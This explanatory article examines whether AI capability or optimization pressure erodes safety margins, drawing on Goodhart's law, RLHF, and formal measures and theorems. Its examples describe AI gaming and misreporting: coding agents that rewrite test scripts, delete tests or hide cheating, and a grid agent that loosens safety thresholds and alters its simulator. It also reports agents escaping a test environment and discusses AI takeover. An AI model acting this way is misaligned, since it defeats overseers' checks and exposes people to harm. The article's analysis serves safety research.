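# Capability or Optimization Pressure: What Erodes the Safety Margins of AI Systems?

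## What is the claim that safety margins shrink as AI gets more capable?

A safety margin is the amount by which something's strength exceeds the load it has to bear. Engineers leave such margins in bridges, lifts and boilers because they never know the loads or the materials exactly. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, apply the same idea to the measures that keep an AI system's behaviour within bounds, but some doubt that it carries over. Building a better bridge does not make its traffic heavier, but these researchers argue that an AI system puts more load on its safety measures as it becomes more capable, so a margin that is ample for this year's system will be gone after enough progress. This is called the erosion argument, and it is one reason given for expecting a catastrophe from AI even if present systems look manageable.

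The load might grow with capability, which is how well a system could do across many different goals if someone directed it at them. Or it might grow with optimization pressure, which is how strongly training, search or the system's own pursuit of a goal pushes outcomes toward high scores on one objective. If capability itself adds the load, every improvement in AI uses up some of the margin. If pressure adds it, developers could in principle build a very capable system and keep the load flat by pushing less hard toward any single score.

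### The engineer's margin

Engineers usually state the margin as a ratio called the safety factor, which is a structure's strength divided by the load its designers expect. If a road bridge would collapse under 600 tonnes and its heaviest expected traffic weighs 200 tonnes, its safety factor is 3 and its margin is 400 tonnes. If better steel doubles the bridge's strength to 1,200 tonnes, the factor rises to 6, because the expected load stays the same.

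Traffic may also grow for reasons unrelated to the bridge's strength. At 2% a year, a load of 200 tonnes takes about 55 years to reach 600, which leaves time to inspect the bridge, reinforce it or set a weight limit. Reinforcing the bridge does not make this traffic grow faster, so the work does not undo its own benefit.

For an AI system, the "structure" is a safety measure, such as a person who reviews the system's work, a filter on its outputs, or a sealed computing environment. The measure's strength is the greatest load it can bear before it fails. The load is less obvious, and understanding it requires knowing how developers tell an AI system what to do.

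### Proxies, rewards and Goodhart's law

Developers mostly cannot tell an AI system directly what they want. A company that wants its chatbot to give honest and useful advice cannot measure honesty and usefulness directly, so it optimizes for users' ratings or test results instead. This measurable objective is the proxy, and it captures only part of the true objective, which is what people actually want.

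In much of present-day AI, the proxy is the reward used in reinforcement learning. A program called the model produces an output, such as an answer to a question or a series of moves in a game, and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more likely and outputs like the badly rewarded ones less likely. Developers repeat this over many outputs. The adjustments depend only on the reward, not on what the developers had in mind when they chose it.

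For a task like giving advice, no formula yields that number, and people are too slow and expensive to rate every output. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their judgements. Its score serves as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to introduce it, told journalists in October 2026 that it "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*. The proxy in RLHF is two steps removed from the goal, since the reward model approximates the raters' judgement, which in turn approximates what is good for people. An answer can score well because it is good, but also because it flatters the rater or because the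 reward model overvalues long answers.

Economists know the general hazard as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had held for years tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control. Similarly, exam results may track how much pupils learn as long as nobody's pay depends on them. If teachers' pay is tied to the results, some of the teaching turns into coaching for the exam, and results rise without pupils learning more. The law concerns the effect of pressure on a measure and includes nothing about how clever the person applying it is.

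An exploit is an outcome that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective. Developers might reward a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, for the share of automated tests its program passes. The agent can raise that share by fixing the program, but it can also write in the expected answers for the few cases the tests check, delete a failing test, or alter the script that counts the passes. Each time its behaviour moves towards one of these exploits, some safety measure has to stop it, such as a reviewer reading the code or a lock on the test files. The load is how strongly and how often a system's behaviour is driven towards exploits.

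### The erosion argument in four steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The proxy is imperfect: some outcomes score well on it and badly on the true objective.
2. A more capable system finds more of these outcomes, and finds them more easily.
3. The load on the safety measures therefore rises with the capability of the system, which is the very thing its developers are working to increase.
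4. A margin fixed in advance therefore runs out at some level of capability.

Few people would dispute that the proxy is imperfect for anything more complicated than a board game, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that more capable systems are better at finding exploits. A weak coding agent may not know that a script counts the passing tests. A stronger one reads the script and sees which line sets the total, so it could change that line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, has published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AI that is smarter than people, which states the general point bluntly. According to the list, running a system at a high level of intelligence is a drastic change of conditions from running it at a lower level. The system has new options in the outside world and probably even more in its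 internal workings, and a problem that developers patched at the lower level may come back.

If the argument is right, a developer who succeeds in making an AI system more capable also creates the load that its safety margins must withstand, whereas building a bridge well does not change the traffic it has to carry.

The last step does not follow from the others as they stand, because a rising load uses up a margin only if it outgrows the strength. Let S(*c*) be the strength of the safety measures at capability *c*, and L(*c*) the load. The margin is S(*c*) − L(*c*), and the argument works only if L overtakes S at a capability that developers will actually reach. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the load starts at 200 and doubles with each generation of systems, and the strength starts at 600.

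| Generation | Load (doubles) | Strength (fixed) | Strength (grows by half) | Strength (doubles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 800 | 600 | 1,350 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 600 | 2,025 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 600 | 3,038 | 9,600 |

If strength is fixed, the load exceeds it at generation 2. If strength doubles each generation, the safety factor stays at 3, and the erosion argument fails even though the load has grown sixteenfold. If strength grows more slowly than the load, the margin can widen at first, here from 400 to 500 to 550, and a developer watching only that difference would feel safer with each of the first two releases. The margin then falls to 425 at generation 3, still more than at the start, and the measures fail at generation 4. The safety factor gives earlier warning because it falls from the start, from 3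 to 2.25, 1.69, 1.27 and 0.95. A load that levels off, at 500 for example, never exceeds even the fixed strength of 600.

It is unclear which column describes AI, and other technologies offer precedents for both. Error-correcting codes still handle noise on communication lines as traffic grows, and fire-resistant materials work in much taller buildings than the first ones that used them. Computer security has had no such lasting solution, because each new layer of infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Optimists about AI also point out that failures lead to stronger designs. Engineers build the next bridge differently after one falls, and developers learn something when a chatbot misbehaves in public.

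MIRI accepts that developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but denies that this will be enough. Past some level of danger, a failure leaves nobody to learn from it, so safety measures have to work the first time they face a system that dangerous. Many of the relevant problems may not have appeared by then. For example, only a fairly advanced system can deliberately behave better than it otherwise would in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the problems of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will first appear after it. The figure of one half is a guess made from admitted ignorance and deserves no weight, but the reasoning around it deserves some. Developers strengthen their measures mainly against failures they have seen or can stage in a laboratory. If greater capability brings kinds of failure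 that nobody has seen, the strength of those measures will lag behind the load on them, however diligent the developers are.

AI safety researchers have also disagreed about whether the bridge is a fair comparison. Most possible bridges would collapse at once, but newly opened bridges rarely do, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Some researchers therefore warn against moving too quickly from "most goals would be disastrous if an AI system pursued them hard" to "the systems people build will be disastrous". Others reply that bridge builders have designs that stand, while nobody can yet sketch the equivalent for a very powerful AI system.

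Part of the same dispute concerns heavy loads. Enough weight will bring down any bridge, however well it is designed. An AI system may differ in a way that, this time, favours the builder. The weight on a bridge comes from outside, but if a program is searching for ingenious ways to harm the people who wrote it, they wrote or trained that search into it and might have written or trained something else. The search is the load here, and on this view builders should stop producing it.

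### Two standards that refuse to rely on a margin

Two design standards grew out of that thought. The stricter one is a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016). In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks the designer to suppose that the AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If its code would then lead to disaster, Yudkowsky counts that as a bug, however far-fetched the supposition, because the designer has written a program that is safe only while it lacks knowledge and power.

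He offers a comparison from spaceflight. Suppose NASA's engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket's engines. They would conclude that the program mishandles some general case, which the alignment happened to expose, even if no such alignment were due for a century. In the same way, a design that would turn harmful with unlimited power has a fault now, and the designer should not count on the system never gaining that power.

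Several familiar precautions fail this test. If programmers watch for sudden gains in power and keep a pause button at hand, they are safe only if no gain comes faster than they can react. A system that detects unvetted gains itself and suspends its own operation does not depend on their reaction time. Lists of forbidden plans also fail, since a sudden flood of new options will include harmful plans that nobody thought to forbid. A system that carries out only the kinds of plan its users have approved does better, because new options are excluded until somebody approves them. Yudkowsky still sees a use for ordinary barriers, such as putting a computer that should not communicate inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but as a second line of defence in case the first fails.

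Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) expressed a related idea in terms that other researchers came to use routinely. A system is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on its power staying limited. Garrabrant describes two ways a system can fail to meet this standard. Designers may expect it to do a task in a particular way, but a smarter version may do it in a new and disastrous way. Or they may restrict the system so that the best remaining route to its goal happens to do something they like, but a smarter version may get around the restrictions.

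Garrabrant also considers a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for faults. If the suggester grows stronger relative to the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. In terms of the table above, the suggester is the load and the checker is the strength. In the comments under the essay, adamShimi objected that one part need not outgrow the other, particularly if developers train both by the same method. This objection assumes that the checker strengthens along with the suggester, as in the column where strength doubles. In another of the essay's examples, capability improves safety. A system that takes only the actions it predicts people would approve of works well when its predictions are accurate, and goes wrong when it is too weak to predict accurately.

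Neither standard includes a method for meeting it. Garrabrant calls robustness to scale very difficult, and concedes that people may have to rely on systems without much of it and "be careful not to push them too far".

### Power or push

That last phrase is about how hard the system optimizes, although the standard it qualifies is about power. The whole argument shifts between the two in this way, and the shift is easier to see in the two standards because they vary different things. The omnipotence test gives the system unlimited capability and leaves its code unchanged. A system that pauses when its powers jump, or keeps to an approved list, can pass, so on this test capability can reach its limit without adding any load. Garrabrant also defines his standard in terms of power, but the check he recommends is to imagine that the thing the AI is optimizing for "were actually maximized". Maximizing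 that proxy takes optimization pressure to its limit. The two exercises are roughly equivalent for a system that pursues its objective as hard as it can, but not for an extremely able system that stops at a good enough result.

The second step of the erosion argument has this ambiguity. It says that a more capable system finds more exploits, but the claim is plausible because of Goodhart's law, which is about optimizing hard for one proxy. A system finds exploits when something drives it to look for them. The coding agent that could rewrite the scoring script, but has no tendency to do so, puts no strain on the safeguards around the script. A much weaker agent, trained long enough against the same few tests, may drift into writing in the expected answers without anything one would call understanding. Capability might still strain safeguards in some other way, without hard optimization of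 any proxy, but that would need a separate argument.

A prominent recent warning relies on the pressure version of the claim. Christiano said in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series on AI risk in Toronto, that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He put the chance at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but said that no such number is based on a quantitative model.

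His explanation starts from training. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on the lectures, developers grade a system's actions and training gradually moves the system toward whatever earns more reward, which may produce a system that looks for loopholes instead of doing what people intended. Agents penalized for cheating may learn to hide it better. The worry is that training rewards high scores over real help, and this applies even to systems that are not superhuman. The lectures discuss ability separately. The first covers how reward might lead AI systems to *try* to take over, and the second covers how they might *succeed* through hacking, persuasion, robots and weapons.

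In real incidents, the effects of capability and optimization pressure are hard to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that the company had built to keep them off the internet. Fakti reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in actions against Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The isolation was a safety measure, and the load on it exceeded its strength. Greater skill could explain this, and so could training that pushed the agents harder toward a score. Telling which would require varying one while holding the other constant.

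## How do capability and optimization pressure differ?

Capability and optimization pressure differ mainly in that capability covers many goals, while pressure concerns only one. A locksmith could open most of the doors in a street but normally opens only those whose owners have called. An untrained burglar who tries every handle puts more pressure on the street's locks. To vary either capability or pressure while holding the other constant, an experimenter has to be able to measure both.

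### Capability as success across many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define capability precisely. Their agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is a state of the world to bring about. A longer goal is a sequence of such states, and its depth is the number of steps. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

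Two numbers describe how capable such an agent is, a failure rate δ and a maximum depth *n*. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot has to succeed at least 72% of the time. Capability rises as δ falls or *n* grows. The definition doesn't depend on which goals people give the agent or whether it would pursue any of them unasked. An agent that could carry out an audit or a fraud equally well has the same capability whichever it is told to do.

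Richens and colleagues also prove that capability brings knowledge. Anyone who can put enough goals to such an agent can work out, from its choices alone, roughly how its environment responds to each action. The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible sub-goals and see which it goes for, since a competent agent picks the likelier one. If an action leads to some result with probability *P*, the estimate recovered in this way is off by at most

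√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a result with a 50% chance and a δ of 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.25 at depth 10 to about 0.07 at depth 100, so an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model of the world. The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment where every state can always be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

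The bound is loosest, relative to *P*, for rare events, so a moderately capable agent can know little about the unusual chains of cause and effect that exploits often depend on. This gives some support to the erosion argument's claim that more capable systems find more exploits, but not to the idea that they will use them.

### Pressure as movement toward one score

Every common measure of pressure starts from a base distribution, the behaviour a system would show before any pressure. The oldest of these measures in AI safety is from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the share of the base distribution that is at least as good as the actual outcome. The pressure, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that share. Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely options counts as 10 bits, because the share is 1/1,024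 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as 19.9 bits.

Each extra bit of optimization halves the size of the target. Bits measure how improbable an outcome was, not how much was at stake. For example, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Setting it takes only one bit, because the switch is equally likely to be on or off.

The measure also depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later essay, argues that it is unclear what a million "random tries" means. Any English sentence is highly optimized compared with a random string of letters, but barely optimized compared with a fluent writer's drafts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which is what one would expect if nobody acted or if somebody took a standard action. For a language model, the natural default is the model's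 own output before the training or search being measured. This makes the measure usable but ties it to the model, since a more capable model starts from better output and needs fewer bits to reach the same good answer.

KL divergence compares whole distributions where Yudkowsky's measure looks at one outcome. If *p*(*x*) is the base probability of outcome *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability under pressure, then

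KL = Σ *q*(*x*) ln( *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) ).

It is zero if the system's outputs have not changed, and it grows as outputs that were once rare become more common. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

A simple way to apply pressure is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers usually put its KL divergence at

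ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula can be derived by ranking each answer by the fraction *u* of the base distribution that scores below it. For a single random answer, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, *u* has density *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging ln(*n u*ⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives the formula. For *n* = 1,024, the result is 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits. This is less than the 10 bits for picking the best item on a list of 1,024, because the best of 1,024 random draws can land slightly above or below the cutoff for the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution.

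Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, where 1 scores higher. However many draws the program makes, the most it can do is output 1 every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each outcome is so rare that *n* draws hardly ever repeat one, as with long passages of text. Even exact KL figures are not directly comparable across optimization methods.

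The Boltzmann rule treats pressure as a dial. It takes each outcome's base probability, multiplies it by e raised to the power *k* times the outcome's proxy score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) e^(*k* × score(*x*)).

At *k* = 0, the rule changes nothing. At *k* = 1, each extra point of score multiplies an outcome's probability relative to the others by 2.7, and at *k* = 5 by 148. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use the rule as their main example of an optimizer, which they define as any procedure that leaves the base distribution unchanged at *k* = 0, never lowers the expected score as *k* rises, and in the limit puts all the probability on the highest scores. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) apply the same rule to an agent's choice of action,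 with expected future reward as the score. Their "optimisation pressure" runs from 0 to 1 and equals e^(−1/*k*), so *k* = 1 corresponds to 0.37 on their scale and *k* = 5 to 0.82.

### Where the pressure sits

Developers apply pressure during training. In RLHF, they commonly reward a model for its score and subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model, to stop it drifting too far. As Beirami and colleagues note, the ideal solution is the Boltzmann rule with *k* = 1/β, so halving β doubles *k*.

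Pressure can also come from search at run time, such as best-of-*n*, which leaves the model unchanged. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a gentler version, in which the program draws *n* answers and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. As *n* grows, the distribution of the chosen answers approaches the Boltzmann distribution, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If developers train a model at one value of *k* and users then select among its answers at another, using the same score, the two exponents add, so an inspector who looks only at the training will underestimate the pressure.

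Finally, the system may pursue a goal itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, which it could measure as often as it liked with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. The researchers estimated what full use of a model's abilities would give by testing each skill separately and simulating an agent that combined them properly.

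Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 even on such modest tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Those models are far weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment shows that a model may not fully use an ability it has, and that this gap can be measured. It also shows why the estimate of ability matters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the drive, so it examines the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

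Optimization pressure during training does not necessarily make the trained system pursue reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes three rival predictions: that powerful AI systems will learn to pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will instill a mixture of habits tied to particular situations, and that the systems may end up with almost any long-term goal. Systems of all three kinds would score well in training, so their scores cannot show which prediction is right.

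### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent can only write an ordinary program, write a good one, or alter the script that counts passed tests, which is an exploit. A less capable agent never finds the exploit, while a more capable one finds it once in a thousand tries before anyone applies optimization pressure.

| Outcome | Proxy score | True value | Base probability, less capable | Base probability, more capable |
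| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.9 |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Exploit | 3 | −10 | 0 | 0.001 |

For the more capable agent at *k* = 5, the Boltzmann rule gives the ordinary program a weight of 0.9 × e⁵, or about 134, the good program 0.099 × e¹⁰, about 2,181, and the exploit 0.001 × e¹⁵, about 3,269. The weights add up to about 5,583, so the exploit's probability is 3,269/5,583, or 58.6%. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its true value and adding the results gives −5.05. The other cases work the same way.

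| System | *k* | Chance of exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less capable | 1 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Less capable | 5 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| More capable | 1 | 0.6% | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| More capable | 5 | 58.6% | 2.56 | −5.05 |

Here capability and pressure do serious harm only in combination. At low pressure, the extra capability makes the result worse by just 0.07. For the less capable agent, the extra pressure improves the result by 0.71. An experimenter who compared the agents only at *k* = 1 would conclude that capability hardly matters, and one who increased the pressure only on the less capable agent would recommend more of it. The harm can't be detected from the proxy score, which is highest in the disastrous case of the four.

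The more capable agent shows overoptimization between *k* = 1 and *k* = 5. Its expected true value rises from 1.09 with no pressure to about 1.17 near *k* = 1.3, then falls, dropping below zero a little above *k* = 3. As *k* grows without limit, the more capable agent's expected true value approaches −10, while the less capable agent's approaches 2.

A developer might respond by making the exploit rarer. The exploit overtakes the good program once *k* exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the good program's base probability to the exploit's. If the exploit's base probability is one in a thousand, this threshold is 4.6, and if it is one in a million, the threshold is 11.5. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer always raises the threshold by 6.9. This is a real margin, but a steady increase in pressure would use it up.

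The comparison also depends on how "equal pressure" is measured. At *k* = 5, the less capable agent has moved 1.96 nats from its base distribution and the more capable one 4.18. If both were matched at about 1.96 nats, the more capable agent would have a *k* of only 3.5 and an expected true value of −0.67. That is still far below 1.94, but the loss is much smaller than at *k* = 5, because the more capable agent moves further from its base distribution at the same *k*. A study that reports "the same pressure" for a small and a large model needs to state which measure it held fixed.

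Run-time search gives the same pattern. If the more capable agent draws 1,000 outcomes and a program keeps the one with the highest score, that outcome is an exploit 63% of the time. These figures would change again under a rule that accepts any score of 2 or more, or one that picks at random from a top fraction of outcomes.

These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions favour the conclusion. For instance, the example assumes that the more capable agent is no better at writing good programs. If its chance of writing one rises to 0.3, the result at *k* = 5 only improves to −1.94. Capability alone can also do harm if it makes exploits common from the start. If the more capable agent altered the script one time in ten by default, its expected true value would be about zero even without optimization pressure.

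### Can training add outcomes as well as favour them?

In the example, no amount of pressure can make the less capable agent cheat, because its probability of cheating is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. In a real language model, few outcomes have a probability of exactly zero, but some are so unlikely that no feasible number of tries would produce them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks where success is effectively a zero-probability event from those a model solves reliably. If reinforcement learning only reweighted what a model could already do, capability and pressure would be easy to separate, because training would add only pressure and would not change the model's reach, the set of outcomes it can bring about.

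Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if training raises success on the first attempt but not success within a large number of attempts, it has mostly made solutions the model could already find more likely. Training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve if it now solves some that it could not solve before with the same large number of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble expanding that range because when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful attempt to reward.

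Several results fit the reweighting view. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's first-try success by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model could already solve each problem at least once in 64 tries, and its average success rate was 23.5% per try. The same paper found that longer training can also modestly improve reasoning.

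The main evidence that training expands what a model can do comes from agents. In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for and use information, a model trained for three rounds scored higher with two attempts than its untrained version did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show everything the untrained model can do. If it finds a solution once in a hundred tries, it would miss that solution in sixteen tries about 85% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, concludes that training sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Training a model on a stronger model's answers more clearly expands what it can do.

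Reinforcement learning can fairly be treated mainly as optimization pressure in short training runs on small models. In long runs on agents, it probably adds some capability too, so an experimenter who uses more training to increase the pressure will change both variables. Even training that only reweights a model's existing behaviours can be dangerous, because it may turn an exploit that the original model produced once in a thousand tries into its usual behaviour.

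### Where the line blurs

"Capability" covers several things that affect the load differently. Greater reach raises the exploit's probability in the example from zero to 0.001. Greater knowledge can do the same if the agent now understands which line of the script sets the total. Search skill is harder to classify because it is itself an ability to apply pressure. An unskilled searcher might need a thousand random attempts to find the exploit, while a skilled one reads the script and finds it on the third attempt. Yudkowsky's measure gives both about 10 bits because it depends only on the outcome. A commenter on his essay distinguished power, which an observer can see in the results, from effort or pressure, which depends on how the searcher works and how many resources it uses.

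Some definitions merge capability and optimization pressure. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which makes capability the ability to apply pressure to many different goals. Cross and colleagues say that their *k* will increase as an agent "becomes more powerful". That is a reasonable assumption about a system that always pursues its objective as hard as it can. For any other system, search skill sets the highest *k* it could apply to a goal, and the pressure is the *k* it does apply. Training has to increase the locksmith's skill, but it need not change the locksmith's habits. The goal-directedness scores of Everitt and colleagues suggest that language models, too, can leave some of their ability unused.

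The measures also fit some kinds of optimization better than others. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes processes that select among options from those that control a situation. A selection process, such as best-of-*n*, can try many options, score each one and output only the winner. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows one path, gets partial feedback on the way and cannot take back a turn. The base distribution is easy to state for selection, because the options can be counted. For control, it depends on what the missile "would have done" without guidance, which has no obviously correct answer. Many systems do both. A chess program controls a game in which every move is final, but chooses each move by searching through many alternatives.

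In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make a related distinction between selecting and intervening. In their simplest model, a regulator accepts only states whose proxy score exceeds some threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure. This selection alone leads to two kinds of failure: high scores are partly due to luck or error, and extreme scores may come from conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Intervening adds another kind, because the regulator's action can break the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher can make a pupil's grade worthless as a measure of learning by changing it, without searching through thousands of pupils.

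A coding agent that rewrites the scoring script is in the same position as the teacher. It acts on the world and can break the measure it is scored by in one step, which may take very few bits if the script is already open. Bits, KL divergence and *k* describe how far behaviour has moved, but for such an agent even a small move can put a heavy load on a safeguard.

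## What do the mathematical proofs hold fixed, and what do they vary?

Most of the theorems that bear on the erosion argument hold capability exactly constant and vary only the optimization pressure, which is hard to do in a laboratory. They concern an agent that knows its surroundings perfectly from the start and pursues a flawed proxy harder and harder. This can be easy to miss because some researchers call the quantity they vary "capability" or "power".

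### A proxy written in advance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe. An objective is consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them.

In the model, a designer's true objective gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes down a proxy for this objective before anyone knows how the environment will respond to the agent. The agent then learns the environment completely, so it knows how likely each outcome is under every policy (a complete plan of action). It carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Its knowledge and the optimization pressure are therefore both at their maximum.

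One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on a proxy that combines the number of outages with whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes give it an excellent proxy score but put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

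Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to define "catastrophe". The first, *V*₀, is the best expected value a policy can have if chosen with no information about the environment or the true objective. They compare this to a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does neither good nor harm. The second, *V̄*, is the best expected value from a perfectly informed agent that maximizes a proxy unrelated to what people want. They expect *V̄* to be close to zero and far below *V*₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *V*† between the two baselines.

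Theorem 1 gives the least information a proxy must carry about the true objective if the agent is to stay above that threshold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × KL( *V*† ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 ).

Here *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent pursues the unrelated proxy. The KL term measures the divergence between two biased coin flips whose chances of heads are the two numbers in the brackets. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent aiming at it would succeed, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

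A simple case shows where the factor 1/*p* comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others, and only a fraction *p* of outcomes will be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. Sort the outcomes at random into 1/*p* groups, and suppose only one group will be attainable. The agent takes the top-scoring outcome in that group, so the proxy is safe only if it ranks a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with any other, so the total information needed is about 1/*p* times the amount needed for one group.

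The size of this minimum depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5 and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 at 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle for an AI developer. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, such as the full record of a coding agent's future prompts, data and logs, and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. For the KL term alone to reach one terabyte at the same threshold, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. They assume, but do not derive, that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

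The independence assumption matters even more. Under it, learning the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other, however similar. Real preferences don't work this way, since anyone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells and all outcomes in a cell have the same value. The factor then depends on whether whole cells are attainable. They argue that it could stay just as large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. That is plausible for a cell of nearly identical futures. In a broad cell, such as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent could almost always reach at least one outcome, so the factor would shrink towards 1.

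Theorem 1 also doesn't compare more capable agents with less capable ones, since the agent always knows everything. The variable closest to capability is the agent's reach, meaning the set of policies available to it. Adding policies can only make outcomes more attainable, which raises *p* and weakens the lower bound. The theorem therefore can't show that danger grows with reach, although a weaker bound doesn't make the agent safer.

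### "Limiting Capabilities" without limiting knowledge

The paper's next section, titled "Limiting Capabilities", contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of simply maximizing the proxy, the agent now chooses its policy at random from a distribution *P* that maximizes

*λ* × (expected proxy score) − KL( *P* ‖ *P*₀ ).

*P*₀ is spread evenly over the policies that achieve *V*₀, the best ones that could be chosen blind. The solution is the Boltzmann rule with *λ* in place of *k*. By Theorem 3, for any positive amount of information, some proxy carrying at most that amount and some *λ* above zero give an expected true value greater than *V*₀. The only condition is that some of the blind choices sometimes turn out better than others.

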